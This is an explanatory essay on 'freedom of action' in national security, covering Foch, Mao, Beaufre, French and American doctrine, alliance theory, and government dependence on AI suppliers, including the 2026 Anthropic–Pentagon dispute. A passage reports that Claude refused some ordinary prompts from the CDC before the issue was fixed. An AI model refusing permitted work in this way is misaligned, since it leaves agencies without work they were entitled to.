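# Freedom of action in national security strategy and its use in policy on advanced AI

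## What freedom of action means in doctrine and strategy

Freedom of action is the ability to choose among courses of action and carry out the chosen one without being blocked by others or by one's own earlier choices. A constraint is anything that removes a course of action or makes it harder to carry out, such as an enemy force, a treaty, a supplier or a deadline. The phrase comes from military theory, where it describes a commander who can still decide where and when to fight. Governments later applied it to foreign policy and weapons buying. In the 2020s it entered the debate about artificial intelligence (AI), and researchers at RAND, an American policy institute, have named a strategy for superintelligence after it.

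In August 1870, early in the Franco-Prussian War, a French army corps lost its freedom of action without meeting an enemy. General de Failly, who commanded the Fifth Corps, had one division at Bitche and two around Sarreguemines, to the west. On the evening of August 4, headquarters ordered him to bring them together at Bitche. A day later Marshal de MacMahon, who faced a German invasion of Alsace, called the whole corps to Reichshoffen, 33 miles from Sarreguemines. Failly had three days, but enemy patrols had appeared along the German frontier, so he left one brigade at Sarreguemines until another corps could relieve it. A second brigade halted at Rohrbach, where its skirmishers mistakenly fired on French troops. The only division to set out for the battle stopped at every crossroads while scouts searched the country. It took more than nine hours to march 14 miles and arrived at five in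 the afternoon, when MacMahon's army was already retreating.

The account comes from *The Principles of War* (1920), the English version of lectures that Ferdinand Foch, later the Allied supreme commander in the First World War, gave at the French staff college and published in 1903. Foch thought that only ignorance stopped Failly. Failly did not know which roads were safe, so he treated all of them as dangerous and tried to hold every town on the way. Foch also blamed Failly's corps for the loss of the battle, though he did not work out what difference its three divisions would have made.

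### Foch and the freedom to obey

Foch lists the principles of war as economy of forces, freedom of action, free disposal of forces, security, "etc." He credits the Greek soldier and writer Xenophon with the idea that the whole art of war lies in keeping freedom of action. The title of Foch's chapter on the subject describes freedom of action as "a function of obedience".

Foch reasoned that a general can direct everything in a small army, but in a large one he can set only the result he wants, because distance, time and the enemy's plans prevent him from prescribing how each division achieves it. A subordinate must therefore choose the means himself and stay able to move toward the result in spite of the enemy. He stays able to do so through security, by which Foch meant the scouts, advance guards and flank guards that let a column keep marching without halting at each rumor. Foch paired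 freedom of action with economy of force, which he understood as using strength well, because guarding uses up troops. Failly's corps had used nearly all of its strength on guarding and had almost none left for the battle.

French officers learn three principles under Foch's name: freedom of action, concentration of efforts and economy of means. Dupas objects to this tradition in *Foch*, a staff-college paper that rereads the lectures. Dupas argues that Foch had at least four principles, and that Foch's chapter on freedom of action is a plea for initiative among subordinates. Today's meaning, staying out of reach of the enemy's will, is in Dupas's view closer to what Foch called the free disposal of forces. Dupas is right about the list but, I think, only half right about the meaning, because in the same chapter Foch tells commanders to escape the enemy's will and calls the principle fundamental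 to all acts of war. He also describes victory as the winner being free to exact what he wants and the loser having to grant it.

Mao Zedong faced a different problem because his army was too weak to win a direct fight. In a 1938 text in *Selected Works of Mao Tse-tung*, written during Japan's invasion of China, he defined initiative as an army's freedom of action and called it "the very life of an army". He compared an army that loses it to a disarmed soldier. Mao granted that initiative depends on strength, and that a healthy man wrestling an invalid has all of it, but such superiority is rare until a war is nearly over. Japan had better arms and organization in 1938 but too few troops for a country of China's size, so the weaker Chinese side could still find a way to gain the initiative.

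Mao wanted the Chinese to attack each Japanese field army with a force two, three or four times as large, catch it on the move and finish quickly. Guerrillas behind the lines would meanwhile pin down the garrisons. Each local success leaves the stronger side with fewer choices, and Mao expected that enough of them would shift the overall balance. Deception and surprise help because a superior force that is unprepared cannot use its superiority. He supports the argument with battles from ancient China to Napoleon, but the smaller force won all of them, so they show only that such victories are possible, not how common they are.

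### Beaufre's struggle for liberty of action

General André Beaufre put freedom of action at the center of all strategy. He had served on the French headquarters staff during the defeat of 1940 and commanded the French forces at Suez in 1956, and he published his *Introduction to Strategy* in 1963. As Shurkin explains in *Grand Strategy Is Total* (2020), Beaufre pictured two opponents who each pick a decisive point where the other is vulnerable and prepare a maneuver to reach it. The winner is the one who stops the other's maneuver and completes his own. The contest of wills is therefore "a struggle for liberty of action", in which each side tries to keep its freedom of action and deny it to the other. Economy of force then means deciding how to divide one's resources among parrying, preparing and striking.

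Beaufre also extended the idea beyond the military. Nuclear weapons had made direct war between major powers suicidal, so he looked to diplomacy, economics and psychology to decide conflicts, with armed force in support. He called this indirect strategy. A state turns to it when the risk of escalation or its own weakness leaves it little liberty of action. Beaufre thought that the less liberty a state has, the more it matters to exploit what remains.

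Beaufre drew his examples from his own career. In the 1930s France had a large, well-equipped army that could only fight a total war after full mobilization. When Hitler sent troops into the Rhineland, the French government had to choose between total war and doing nothing. A small mobile force would have given it an option in between, meaning another available course of action that it could take or decline. At Suez the constraint was political. Britain and France had the troops to attack Egypt but had not secured American acquiescence, and Beaufre doubted that any success in battle could then have brought the result they wanted.

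Beaufre's formula suits enemies who want incompatible things. It works less well when both sides face the same constraint. If two governments in a crisis each have ten minutes to decide whether an attack is under way, a measure that gives each of them an hour leaves both with more freedom of action.

### How armed forces use the term now

French joint doctrine still puts freedom of action first among its principles. The *Concept d'emploi des forces* (2013), by the French armed forces' joint doctrine center (CICDE), defines it as keeping a sufficient margin of initiative and remaining master of one's choices ("rester maître de ses choix"). Against an enemy, this means choosing the place, time and method, with enough in reserve to counter his moves. With allies, it means having an independent view of the situation and the credibility to influence decisions that affect French forces. At the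 national level, France needs its own capacity to assess, decide and act, and to sustain a prolonged operation.

Two further elements, reversibility and legitimacy, have no real counterpart in Foch's chapter. Reversibility means that a commander should be able to redirect an operation, change its nature or pull out. This matters because even an operation that goes well can end in a commitment, a choice that is difficult or impossible to reverse. CICDE also holds that freedom of action is not unlimited and must stay within national and international legitimacy. On the French view, a legal obligation is therefore part of the setting in which a state acts freely, even when it rules out a course of action.

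NATO's joint doctrine also makes freedom of action a separate principle, stressing that superiors should place as few restrictions on a commander as they can. This is close to Foch's concern with subordinates. Neither the nine American principles of war nor the ten British ones include freedom of action by name. Both traditions treat it mainly as something a force gains from security, reasoning that Foch would have recognized. In practice, the French text also covers allies and national decision-making, while the American and British lists cover only the conduct of operations.

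### From the battlefield to procurement

Britain made the wider use official in *National security through technology* (2012), a Ministry of Defence white paper on how the ministry would buy equipment and technology. In it, the UK government defined freedom of action as the ability to "determine our internal and external affairs" and to pursue the national interest without interference from foreign governments or other bodies, while meeting the country's legal obligations.

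For a particular piece of equipment, freedom of action means assurance that the government can use it whenever it needs to and that it will perform as required. The government distinguishes this from operational advantage, which is the edge that better equipment, training or intelligence gives over a particular opponent. A radar jammer may confer an advantage because it is the best in the world, but if only a foreign company can reprogram it, and that company's government can forbid the work, the buyer is not free to rely on it.

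The white paper's examples include high-grade cryptography, which government needs for secure internal communication, and electronic warfare, where crews may need a quick update when new intelligence arrives. To protect such a capability, the government would seek assured access to skills, facilities, critical technologies and legal permissions. The permissions matter because someone else's intellectual property rights can prevent a repair.

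UK officials were to identify the smallest critical component that needed protection, work out what protecting it would cost, and then judge whether the country could afford it. The government did not promise to protect everything. It also acknowledged that when countries guard their own freedom of action, they distort the defense market for one another, and even close allies withhold technology from each other. A measure that one state takes to protect its own independence can therefore narrow another's choices, even without hostile intent.

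### Three senses, and the question each has to answer

"Freedom of action" now covers a commander's room to maneuver, a government's room to decide and a state's independence in technology. A claim about any of these is incomplete unless it specifies who has the freedom, what they are free from and what they are free to do.

| Sense | For whom | From what | To do what |
|---|---|---|---|
| Room to maneuver | A commander | The enemy, poor information, overly detailed orders | Move and fight at a chosen time and place |
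| Room to decide | A government | Pressure from rivals and allies, legal limits, lack of time or of intermediate options | Adopt a policy, change it or abandon it |
| Independence in technology | A state and the bodies that run its systems | Suppliers and foreign governments that can withhold parts, updates or access | Use, maintain and change the systems it relies on |

A gain in one row can be a loss in another. A government that buys the best foreign system available may give its commanders more room to maneuver this year but also give the seller leverage over its decisions for the next twenty years. It is just as important to specify what the freedom is from. Social Europe's *Technological sovereignty and a sepia image Britain*, an opinion piece on Britain after Brexit, argued that Britain could gain freedom of action from the European Union, in areas such as trade and technology rules,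 only by subordinating itself to the United States. Whether or not that was fair, a minister who announced "more freedom of action" would have told the public very little without naming the power Britain would be free from.

The technological sense is the least settled. In March 2026 a British parliamentary committee found that the government had "no agreed, written definition" of sovereignty in this area, according to UK Defence Journal's *UK lacks clear plan for sovereign capabilities MPs warn*. The term was usually understood to mean the ability to develop, sustain and control critical technologies autonomously. The committee asked the government to write a definition with different levels of sovereignty and to say which technologies it intended to develop.

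Ministers declined in a reply that the Joint Committee on the National Security Strategy (2026) published in June. They argued that the approach had to stay flexible because other states increasingly turn dependencies into weapons, and that a published list would go out of date and could reveal weaknesses to hostile actors. A definition need not identify any weak points, so the risk of revealing them is a poor reason to go without one, though it is a decent reason to keep the list private.

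Similar differences appear in AI policy. PoliticsHome contrasts France, which has treated AI sovereignty as independence and is trying to build its own set of AI technologies, with a British approach that some observers consider more pragmatic. People in Britain fear that Washington could cut off access to American AI. A pragmatic policy accepts some of that dependence, so the government has to work out which American AI the country could not do without.

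### Power, sovereignty and strategic autonomy

Power is a state's capacity to affect what others do, while its freedom of action depends on how far others can prevent what it does. A state can have considerable power but little freedom of action. The National Institute for Public Policy (2025), an American research institute, says a nation has technological power when other countries must rely on its systems to keep their own working. By the institute's figures, Taiwan makes 90 percent of the world's top microchips, and it has used that position to attract Western investment and security guarantees. Yet Taiwan still has little room to decide its own international status because China threatens force. Mao drew the same distinction for armies, calling superiority the basis of initiative but not initiative itself.

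Sovereignty is a right, whereas freedom of action is an ability. CCDCOE's *National position of the United Kingdom (2022)*, part of a collection by a NATO-accredited cyber defense center, contains a British government statement on international law in cyberspace. The statement quotes the International Court of Justice on the rule that no state may use coercion to interfere in matters that sovereignty leaves each state to decide freely, such as its political system and foreign policy. A country whose fighter aircraft cannot fly without foreign spare parts still holds that right in full, but it lacks the ability to act on some of its decisions. The 2012 white paper blurs this distinction when it describes freedom of action as the essence of national sovereignty.

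Sovereignty has more than one meaning, which affects how people judge treaties. The article *Sovereignty fictions in the United Kingdom's trade agenda* contrasts sovereignty as a right to be left alone with sovereignty as recognition that a state is an autonomous agent. A trade agreement looks like a loss on the first view, but on the second, making agreements is one of the things a sovereign state does, and a state that nobody would negotiate with would be worse off.

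Strategic autonomy is a state's capacity to pursue its main interests without depending on another state's consent or supplies. CICDE calls it the key to freedom of decision and action, which makes it a means to freedom of action, though there can be other means. The UK government held in 2012 that joint programs with allies do not harm sovereignty as long as Britain keeps the freedoms it judges essential, and that such programs can bring technology it would not otherwise have. A partner can therefore add to a state's options while reducing its autonomy. A state that makes everything at home is more autonomous but may have fewer options, because production may cost so much that it can afford little else, or take too long in a crisis.

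### Terms from AI policy and arms control

The application to AI needs a few more definitions.

- **Advanced AI** means AI systems at or beyond the current frontier of general capability, including systems that nobody has built yet.
- **Superintelligence** is AI far better than humans at nearly all cognitive tasks.
- **Compute** is the chips and data centers that developers use to train and run AI systems.
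- **Arms control** means agreed limits on the development, possession, testing or use of weapons or other dangerous capabilities.
- **Verification** is the means by which parties to an agreement check that the others are keeping it.

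## What limits a state's freedom of action and how states protect it

A planner can start by listing what a government may need to do, such as defend an ally or keep its own communications running, and ask what could stop it from doing each one. Most of these constraints fall into seven categories. Each constraint has a usual remedy, but the planner must also examine the remedy, because its drawbacks may outweigh the freedom it protects or it may create a new dependence.

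| Constraint | What it removes | How a state notices | Usual remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rival forces | Access to a region, or any action the rival can punish | War games and intelligence show that a plan fails or costs too much | Stronger forces, a reserve, a national nuclear deterrent |
| Allies | Action that needs their troops, territory or approval | An ally refuses, delays or sets conditions | Forces that can act alone, bases and access rights in several countries |
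| Law | Action that a treaty, court or statute forbids | Lawyers object during planning, or a court takes up a case | Legal authority prepared in advance |
| Material dependence | Use of equipment once a supplier stops deliveries | The supply chain leads back to one company or country | Several suppliers, stockpiles, domestic industry |
| Money | Whatever the budget cannot cover after existing commitments | Programs run late or crowd each other out | Multi-year budgets, fewer commitments |
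| Domestic consent | Action that voters, parliament or recruits will not support for long | Votes, polls and recruitment fall short | Early debate, limited aims |
| Time | Any option that takes longer to prepare than the crisis allows | Exercises against the clock end too late | Early warning, ready forces, fewer steps before a decision |

### Matching remedies to constraints

Rival forces limit a state's freedom of action most plainly when they can keep it out of a region. SGDSN, which coordinates French defense and security policy for the prime minister, wrote in its *National Strategic Review 2025* (2025) that mass drone and missile attacks now pose this challenge. France therefore needs forces that can fight their way in by suppressing air defenses and striking far behind the front. A government can also protect its freedom of action by using such forces sparingly. For this reason, General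 Thierry Burkhard asked in *Strategic Vision of the Chief of Defense Staff* (2021) for close attention to the scale, length and aims of each French intervention.

The right remedy for material dependence depends on whether the material lasts in storage. French nuclear weapons need uranium, plutonium and tritium, a radioactive gas. France has dismantled its plants for making weapons uranium and plutonium and recycles its existing stock, according to the Ministère des Armées' 2026 brochure *La dissuasion nucléaire française*. Half of any tritium stockpile decays every 12 years, so the president ordered a national program to keep producing it. Planners should likewise check whether anything else they intend to stockpile, including software, would remain usable.

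For ordinary supplies, SGDSN wants officials to find the weak points in each supply chain, decide which goods are vital and know which companies they could mobilize quickly. French law already allows the government to require defense companies to hold stockpiles. A government that waits for a crisis before asking for such a power may run out of stocks before the legislature grants it.

Money limits every other remedy. In August 2026 the French Parliament's *Loi n° 2026-791* (2026) updated the country's military program to 2030. The Sénat, the upper house, reported that the bill brought total resources for 2024 to 2030 to €441.6 billion, and noted that the increase would not go only to strengthening the forces. Such a program lets the ministry and its suppliers plan ahead, but parliament still votes the money each year. In the lower house, the Assemblée nationale, one speaker in the 2026 budget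 debate accused the government of bending to American wishes at the expense of the health system.

Opponents can also try to weaken domestic consent. Beaufre described a strategy of wearing the enemy out, in which guerrillas only have to hold on while their side uses propaganda and diplomacy abroad and in the enemy's own country. As Shurkin explains, Beaufre thought one of the worst responses was to announce a deadline for leaving. A government that sets a deadline constrains itself, and the enemy only has to wait.

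Constraints also make one another worse. Beaufre believed that without American acquiescence, the Suez operation could succeed only if it was aggressive and very fast. Civilian leaders then hesitated for months, and the resulting plan was too slow. A planner who assessed allies and time separately could have judged each problem manageable. In peacetime, states can make a more modest gain by simplifying administration. Burkhard argued that simpler procedures save time at every level and so add to freedom of action every day.

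### What an ally gives and takes away

Allies can both protect and limit a state's freedom of action. They can supply troops, bases and intelligence, but they expect something in return. In his 1991 article "Alliances and Asymmetry", the political scientist James Morrow defined security as a state's ability to preserve the parts of the status quo it likes, and autonomy as its ability to pursue changes it wants. When a strong state and a weak one form an alliance, the weak state gains security from the other's protection. In return, it gives up autonomy, for example by granting bases or aligning its foreign policy with its ally's, and these concessions give the strong state more autonomy.

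Morrow expected unequal alliances to be easier to form and to last longer than alliances between equals, because each side has something different to offer. Data on alliances since 1815 supported this. He also expected changes in a member's strength to strain an alliance, because a weak ally that grows stronger needs less protection and will give up less autonomy to get it.

"The Security Dilemma in Alliance Politics" (1984), by another American political scientist, Glenn Snyder, describes two fears that remain after states sign an alliance. One is abandonment, in which the ally fails to help, and the other is entrapment, in which the ally drags a state into a war over interests that state does not share. Reducing one risk tends to increase the other. A firm promise makes the ally less likely to leave but may encourage it to take risks, and if the state restrains its ally by keeping the promise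 vague, the ally may look for other partners. The state that needs the alliance more usually fears abandonment more and is less able to refuse its ally's requests.

### France leaves the integrated command

France in the 1960s had reason to fear both. In a war, NATO's integrated command would have put French units under allied officers, led by an American general. Yet French strategists doubted that the United States would defend Europe if the Soviet Union could destroy American cities in reply. Beaufre read President Kennedy's doctrine of graduated response as a sign that the Americans might not.

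President Charles de Gaulle (1966) announced in his March 7 *Letter From President de Gaulle to President Johnson* that France would leave NATO's integrated commands and stop placing forces at NATO's disposal. It would also recover full sovereignty over its territory, which he said the permanent presence of allied forces and their constant use of French airspace had impaired. France would stay in the alliance and, unless East-West relations changed fundamentally, would still fight beside any ally that suffered an unprovoked attack. De Gaulle offered to negotiate how French and allied forces would cooperate, especially in Germany. France thus kept its promise to help its allies while leaving the arrangements that would have settled in advance how it did so.

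President Lyndon Johnson rejected the argument about sovereignty. In his reply, which appears in Theatrum Belli's *Le Général de Gaulle retire la France du commandement intégré de l'OTAN*, he called the presence of allied forces "a wise and far-seeing exercise of French sovereignty" because they had come at France's invitation. Johnson was right that an invitation can be a sovereign act, but de Gaulle was exercising the same sovereignty when he withdrew it. Johnson's military objection was harder to answer. He thought that deterrence required allies to prepare commands and plans before a war.

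France partly met that objection. In December 1966 it agreed with West Germany on stationing 60,000 French troops there, according to CVCE, a European history archive. In August 1967 General Ailleret, the French chief of staff, reached a further agreement with NATO's supreme commander, General Lemnitzer.

The move was expensive for both sides. The United States withdrew eight aircraft squadrons from French bases, along with 7,500 air force personnel and 15,000 dependents. TIME's *NATO* put the possible American cost at $500 million and France's expected loss of spending by American servicemen at no less than that over the next few years. France later agreed to pay $100 million for American property left behind, according to the Senate Finance Committee's *Settlement for FRELOC Debt*. NATO's military headquarters moved to Belgium, and France lost much of its influence over its neighbors' war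 plans. It rejoined the integrated command in 2009 but still does not take part in NATO's nuclear planning.

Because American troops remained in West Germany, between France and the Soviet army, France still benefited from much of the protection it had declined to help organize. A country on the front line would have given up more security by making the same choice.

### What the French nuclear force cost and provided

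De Gaulle's letter cited the growth of France's own forces as one reason for the change, which fits Morrow's account of a weaker ally becoming stronger. However, *Unfit for purpose*, an article in the journal *Cold War History*, argues that France's nuclear force was neither independent nor credible at the time, and would not be until 1974 at the earliest.

The main evidence comes from the Mirage IV bomber, which entered service in 1964. Air force planners had settled on about 40 bombers by assuming a joint attack with the United States and Britain on 20 Soviet cities, two of them assigned to France. They calculated that France would need at least 316 to attack alone. The bombers also relied on 12 American tankers for in-flight refueling, which added only about 300 miles to their range. That left them 1,350 miles from Moscow with fuel for at most 860.

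Some French officials expected the force to work differently. In 1962 the ambassador in Washington, Hervé Alphand, wrote that its main purpose was to trigger the use of American nuclear weapons without consulting the Americans. De Gaulle privately called it "the starter". In Snyder's terms, France was using its own force to entrap its ally as insurance against abandonment. France would have gained freedom partly by reducing America's freedom to stay out of a nuclear war.

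The nuclear program also left the rest of the French forces with fewer options. It consumed half of military spending in the 1960s, 40 percent in the 1970s and a third in the 1980s, according to Chemins de mémoire (2020), a French government history site. The air force shrank from 400 combat aircraft in 1970 to 200 in 1994. In its review of the 1969 budget, the Sénat found that the program was running more than six months late on average and that cuts to conventional forces could become dangerous. The burden is lighter now. The 2026 budget gave the deterrent €6.1 billion, about 11 percent of defense spending excluding pensions.

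France's third missile submarine allowed it to keep one at sea at all times, which is the basis of its present claim about freedom of action. SGDSN argues that forces that are always ready keep an enemy from catching France off guard, and so help the president stay free to act whatever happens. An adversary cannot count on paralyzing France with threats, and having nuclear forces both in submarines and on aircraft gives the president more than one way to respond.

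This claim is hard to test because nobody can count the threats that rivals decided not to make. Francis Perrin, a head of the French atomic energy agency, also pointed out a limit to it in 1959, when he warned de Gaulle that a few atomic weapons could create an illusion of independence, since France could not use them in smaller wars or even to resist outside pressure. Britain already had the bomb during the Suez crisis, but it did not help. SGDSN now addresses this problem by pairing the deterrent with strong conventional forces, which can answer lesser attacks and force an aggressor to reveal its intentions.

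In the 2025 review, SGDSN accepts "shared, carefully managed dependencies" with partners and calls NATO the only organization able to handle a major war in Europe. It worries more about French industry's dependence on foreign suppliers of cloud computing and AI.

In March 2026 President Emmanuel Macron announced the first increase in French warheads since 1992 and a policy of "forward deterrence", which CSIS's *Macron's Île-Longue Speech* (2026) describes as the practical form of France's offer to protect its European partners. French officials had previously mentioned allied participation in nuclear exercises and, at most, stationing French nuclear aircraft at allied bases, according to OSW's *Sovereign yet forward-oriented towards Europe* (2026). The French president alone would still decide whether to use the weapons. In the 1960s TIME's *Europe* criticized de Gaulle for expecting the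 rest of Europe to depend on France in the way he refused to depend on the United States. That criticism still applies, because the French offer to Germany or Poland is another case of Morrow's exchange, with France as the stronger partner. A second protector does, however, make them less dependent on the United States.

### Global freedom of action in the 2005 American strategy

The United States had far more power than France and wanted to be able to act almost anywhere. In *The National Defense Strategy of The United States of America* (2005), the Department of Defense made it an objective to "retain global freedom of action". The department reasoned that the country could not influence what it could not reach, so it had to secure access to key regions, lines of communication and the global commons (space, cyberspace, and international waters and airspace).

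Its remedies follow the planner's list closely. To counter distance and hostile forces, the department wanted a network of large permanent bases, smaller sites for rotating units, and bare facilities with few or no American staff. It also wanted to avoid concentrating too much in a few places. It planned to save time by storing equipment abroad and at sea and by improving early warning. New agreements with host countries would give American forces as much freedom as possible to deploy and train, and would protect American personnel from transfer to the International Criminal Court. The department also planned to limit its adversaries' strategic options, which was the other half of the struggle for liberty of action that Beaufre described.

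The department caused lasting argument by listing, among American vulnerabilities, opponents who employ "a strategy of the weak using international fora, judicial processes, and terrorism". An opinion piece at Common Dreams (2005) read this as a sign of official paranoia. A milder reading is that hostile governments do bring cases and sponsor resolutions to constrain a stronger opponent, and planners can reasonably expect this. But many weak states use courts and international forums because they have no other protection, and grouping these with terrorism made lawful opposition look like a kind of attack.

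The sentence was also hard to reconcile with the rest of the strategy. The department asked states to respect customary international law and the obligations they had freely accepted, and it criticized "problem states" for violating agreements. The same list of vulnerabilities began with the admission that the United States could not meet global security challenges alone, and it included a prediction that American predominance would breed resentment and resistance. Douglas Feith, the Pentagon's head of policy, went further when he presented the strategy, telling reporters that in practice only other countries could do much of what the United States wanted for its own security, according to a Department of Defense (2005) news story.

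### Whether a leading state gains by accepting limits

The American political scientist John Ikenberry explained in *After Victory* (2001) why a dominant state might choose to restrain itself. A state that wins a major war has more power than it is likely to keep. Weaker states fear that it will dominate or abandon them, so they may resist it or form a bloc against it. The leader can reassure them by joining institutions that limit how it uses its power and give them a voice in its decisions. In return, they accept an order that suits the leader. The leader needs fewer resources to enforce its will, and because institutions are difficult to replace, the arrangement can continue after the leader's advantage has shrunk.

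Ikenberry's main example is the American-led order after 1945, including NATO. He thought democracies could make this bargain more credibly because their open politics let allies see decisions coming and lobby against them. On his account, the freedom that the Department of Defense sought in 2005 was partly self-defeating, because a leading state that escapes institutional limits also weakens the reassurance that made other states willing to lend it bases and troops.

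Realists, who explain international politics mainly by power and the fear of attack, doubt that institutions have this much effect. John Mearsheimer argued in "The False Promise of International Institutions" (1994) that institutions mostly reflect the distribution of power and have little independent effect on what states do. In a 2001 review essay on *After Victory*, Randall Schweller argued that the Soviet threat held the Western allies together and that a dominant state will not let institutions bind it when the stakes are high. Stephen Brooks and William Wohlforth argued in *World Out of Balance* (2008) that a state that breaks one institution's rules does not necessarily lose its reputation in others, so a leading state can choose which rules to follow, with consequences it can tolerate.

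The 2003 invasion of Iraq partly supports both the realists and Ikenberry. Turkey, a NATO ally, refused to let American ground forces attack from its territory after a vote in its parliament. The United States lost its planned northern front but could still invade from the south, as the realists would expect, and it took Baghdad within weeks. Ikenberry's argument is stronger for the years of occupation that followed, which depended much more on what other governments would contribute.

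Whether institutional limits hurt or help a leading state therefore depends partly on the task. The state loses most from them when it can finish a job quickly with its own forces. It gains more from them when it needs other states' bases, intelligence or law enforcement for many years, or when it expects its lead to shrink and wants rules that will still bind a rival that has grown stronger.

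## Keeping control of the AI systems a state depends on

A government can lose freedom of action to its own suppliers as well as to rivals and allies. When an agency relies on an AI model for its daily work, the company that made the model may be able to withdraw it, change it or forbid some uses, and the agency may need months to replace it. The American government spent much of 2026 in court over such a dispute.

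### An audit of dependence

Officials can find out how exposed they are by asking six questions about each AI system they rely on.

- Who can withdraw it? The supplier may end the contract, a cloud company may close the account, or a foreign government may forbid the service.
- Who can change it? A new version may behave differently on the same task.
- Who can watch its use? Prompts can reveal what an agency is investigating or planning.
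- Who can refuse a task? A contract may forbid it, or the developer may have trained the model to decline.
- How long would replacement take? The count runs until a substitute has passed its tests and staff can work with it.
- Can officials stop the system in mid-task, and what would it leave half done?

A supplier's control over an AI model depends heavily on where the model runs. Anthropic, an American AI company, supplied its Claude models to the US Department of Defense, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War. In its *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California found that Anthropic could not access, alter or shut down a model once it was running on the department's systems. The company also could not read the department's prompts. To change a model, Anthropic had to train a new one, which the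 department and its cloud providers tested before use. A company that runs a model in its own data center usually has much more control.

An auditor checking who can refuse a task should test the system on a government agency's real tasks, because the contract will not settle the question. Anthropic's limits on military use were contract terms that it had no technical means of enforcing. Yet in 2025 Claude refused some prompts from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, the American public health agency, because the agency was using the ordinary commercial version. Anthropic and its partners then worked with the government to fix the problem.

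A contract can do more to limit surveillance and changes to a system. Pentagon guidance on AI-assisted software development took effect in September 2026, according to MeriTalk's *Pentagon CIO Sets Rules for AI-Assisted Software Development*. Suppliers must guarantee that they will not share the department's prompts or use them to train outside models, and they must let officials audit and monitor use. Software teams must also record which models and versions they used. ExecutiveGov's *DOW CIO Issues Accelerated Mission Software Policy* reports that contracts must secure enough intellectual property and data rights for the department to run and modify its software over the long term.

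### The audit for one agency

Suppose a customs agency uses AI to check 10,000 cargo declarations a day, of which 100 conceal illegal goods. A leading commercial model catches 90 of these. An open-weight model, one whose trained parameters anyone can download and run, catches 80. Without AI, officers can check only 2,000 declarations a day. They are as accurate as the commercial model, so they catch 18 illegal shipments.

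| | Single supplier | Two suppliers | Self-hosted open-weight model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who can withdraw it | The supplier or its government | Either supplier, for its own model | Nobody can take back the downloaded copy |
| Who can change it | The supplier | Each supplier, for its own model | The agency |
| Who can watch its use | The supplier, unless the agency hosts the model | Both suppliers, on the same condition | The agency |
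| Who can refuse a task | The supplier by contract, or the model through its training | The same, but the other supplier may accept | The model, until the agency retrains it |
| Time to replace | 180 days | 10 days | No supplier to replace |
| Stopping in mid-task | Through a control that the supplier provides | Through two different controls | Through a control that the agency must build |
| Yearly cost | $10 million | $13 million | $15 million |

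If the single supplier withdraws without notice, the agency misses 72 more illegal shipments a day than usual, or 12,960 over the 180 days before a replacement is ready. These figures are invented, except for the 180 days, which is the time the Pentagon gave its own offices to remove Claude.

With two suppliers, the smaller one already handles 2,000 declarations a day. If the main supplier leaves, the smaller one needs ten days to take on the rest, and officers check another 2,000 by hand in the meantime. The agency misses 54 extra shipments a day over that period, or 540 in all. If the yearly risk of a cut-off is 10 percent, having the second supplier means the agency misses an average of 1,242 fewer shipments a year for an extra $3 million, or about $2,400 per shipment.

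The self-hosted model avoids the cut-off but misses ten more illegal shipments a day, or 3,650 a year. It beats a single supplier only if the yearly risk of a cut-off is above about 28 percent (3,650 divided by 12,960). If the open-weight model caught 88 illegal shipments instead of 80, that threshold would fall to about 6 percent, so the agency should repeat the test whenever a better open-weight model appears.

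Two suppliers are the best choice here as long as they don't fail together. If both are American and Washington forbids them to serve the agency's country, the loss is again 12,960 shipments. An agency worried about this could keep an open-weight model installed and tested as a standby. If switching took two days, the agency would miss 144 extra shipments during the switch and ten a day for the remaining 178 days, or 1,924 in total.

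### The dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon

American defense and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024, and in July 2025 Anthropic won a two-year Pentagon agreement worth up to $200 million. Anthropic's terms for military customers allowed offensive cyber operations and the analysis of foreign intelligence, but banned mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. That fall the Pentagon wanted to put Claude on a new platform, GenAI.mil, and asked Anthropic to accept "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of its other restrictions but kept those two bans.

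Dario Amodei, the company's chief executive, defended the conditions in his *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War* (2026). The government can legally buy records of Americans' movements and web browsing without a warrant, and he warned that AI could assemble them into a full picture of anyone's life. He accepted that fully autonomous weapons might one day prove critical to national defense, but objected to them mainly because he thought current models were too unreliable to run them. He offered to help the department move to another supplier if it preferred one.

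Two days earlier, Secretary of War Pete Hegseth had given Anthropic until 5 p.m. on February 27 to accept. If it refused, he would either designate it a supply-chain risk, which would shut it out of defense work, or use the Defense Production Act to compel it to provide Claude without the limits. Amodei pointed out that Hegseth was threatening to treat the company as a danger while also treating its product as essential. More than an hour before the deadline, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, with a six-month phase-out for some. Hegseth announced that no military contractor could do any business with the company. In March he formally designated it a supply-chain risk under two laws.

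The official case rested on a four-page memorandum by Emil Michael, the under secretary who was also negotiating with Anthropic. Michael argued that the company might disable Claude or change its behavior during a military operation. He later said that, at a December meeting, Anthropic's leaders had expected the department to call them in real time for permission to exceed one of the limits. Such an arrangement would seriously constrain a commander. After Anthropic sued, the department dropped the claim about interference during operations and argued instead that the company might corrupt a future version of Claude.

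On August 27 the California court ruled for Anthropic on most of its claims. One of the two laws, Section 3252, covers the risk that an "adversary" may sabotage or subvert a national security system. Judge Rita Lin held that the law was aimed at covert acts, and that a supplier does not become an adversary by openly insisting on contract terms. The day after Hegseth signed the designation, Michael had emailed Amodei about a new contract, saying "we are very close here", which is hard to reconcile with a real fear of sabotage. Lin also found that officials had violated the First Amendment by punishing Anthropic for criticizing them, and had given it no chance to respond beforehand. She left the department free to choose another supplier.

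On September 25, the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court, voted two to one to uphold the other designation, which was made under the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018. The act covers the risk that "any person" may sabotage "or otherwise manipulate" a product. According to National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban*, Judge Gregory Katsas held that training Claude not to perform certain tasks counts as manipulation, whatever the motive. The court accepted Hegseth's preference for a "clean break" over a slow review of each system that used Claude. By then, the government had dropped its claim that Anthropic could tamper with a model already in use, but Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) notes that the company's control over training and its ability to offer updates were enough for the majority.

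The two rulings are compatible on the meaning of the statutes, since one statute requires hostility and the other, on the majority's reading, does not. Katsas and his colleague even said they had "no reason to doubt" Anthropic's "noble intentions", according to ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026). The rulings conflict over why the government acted. Lin found that it was retaliating for speech, while the appeals court attributed the ban to the contract dispute.

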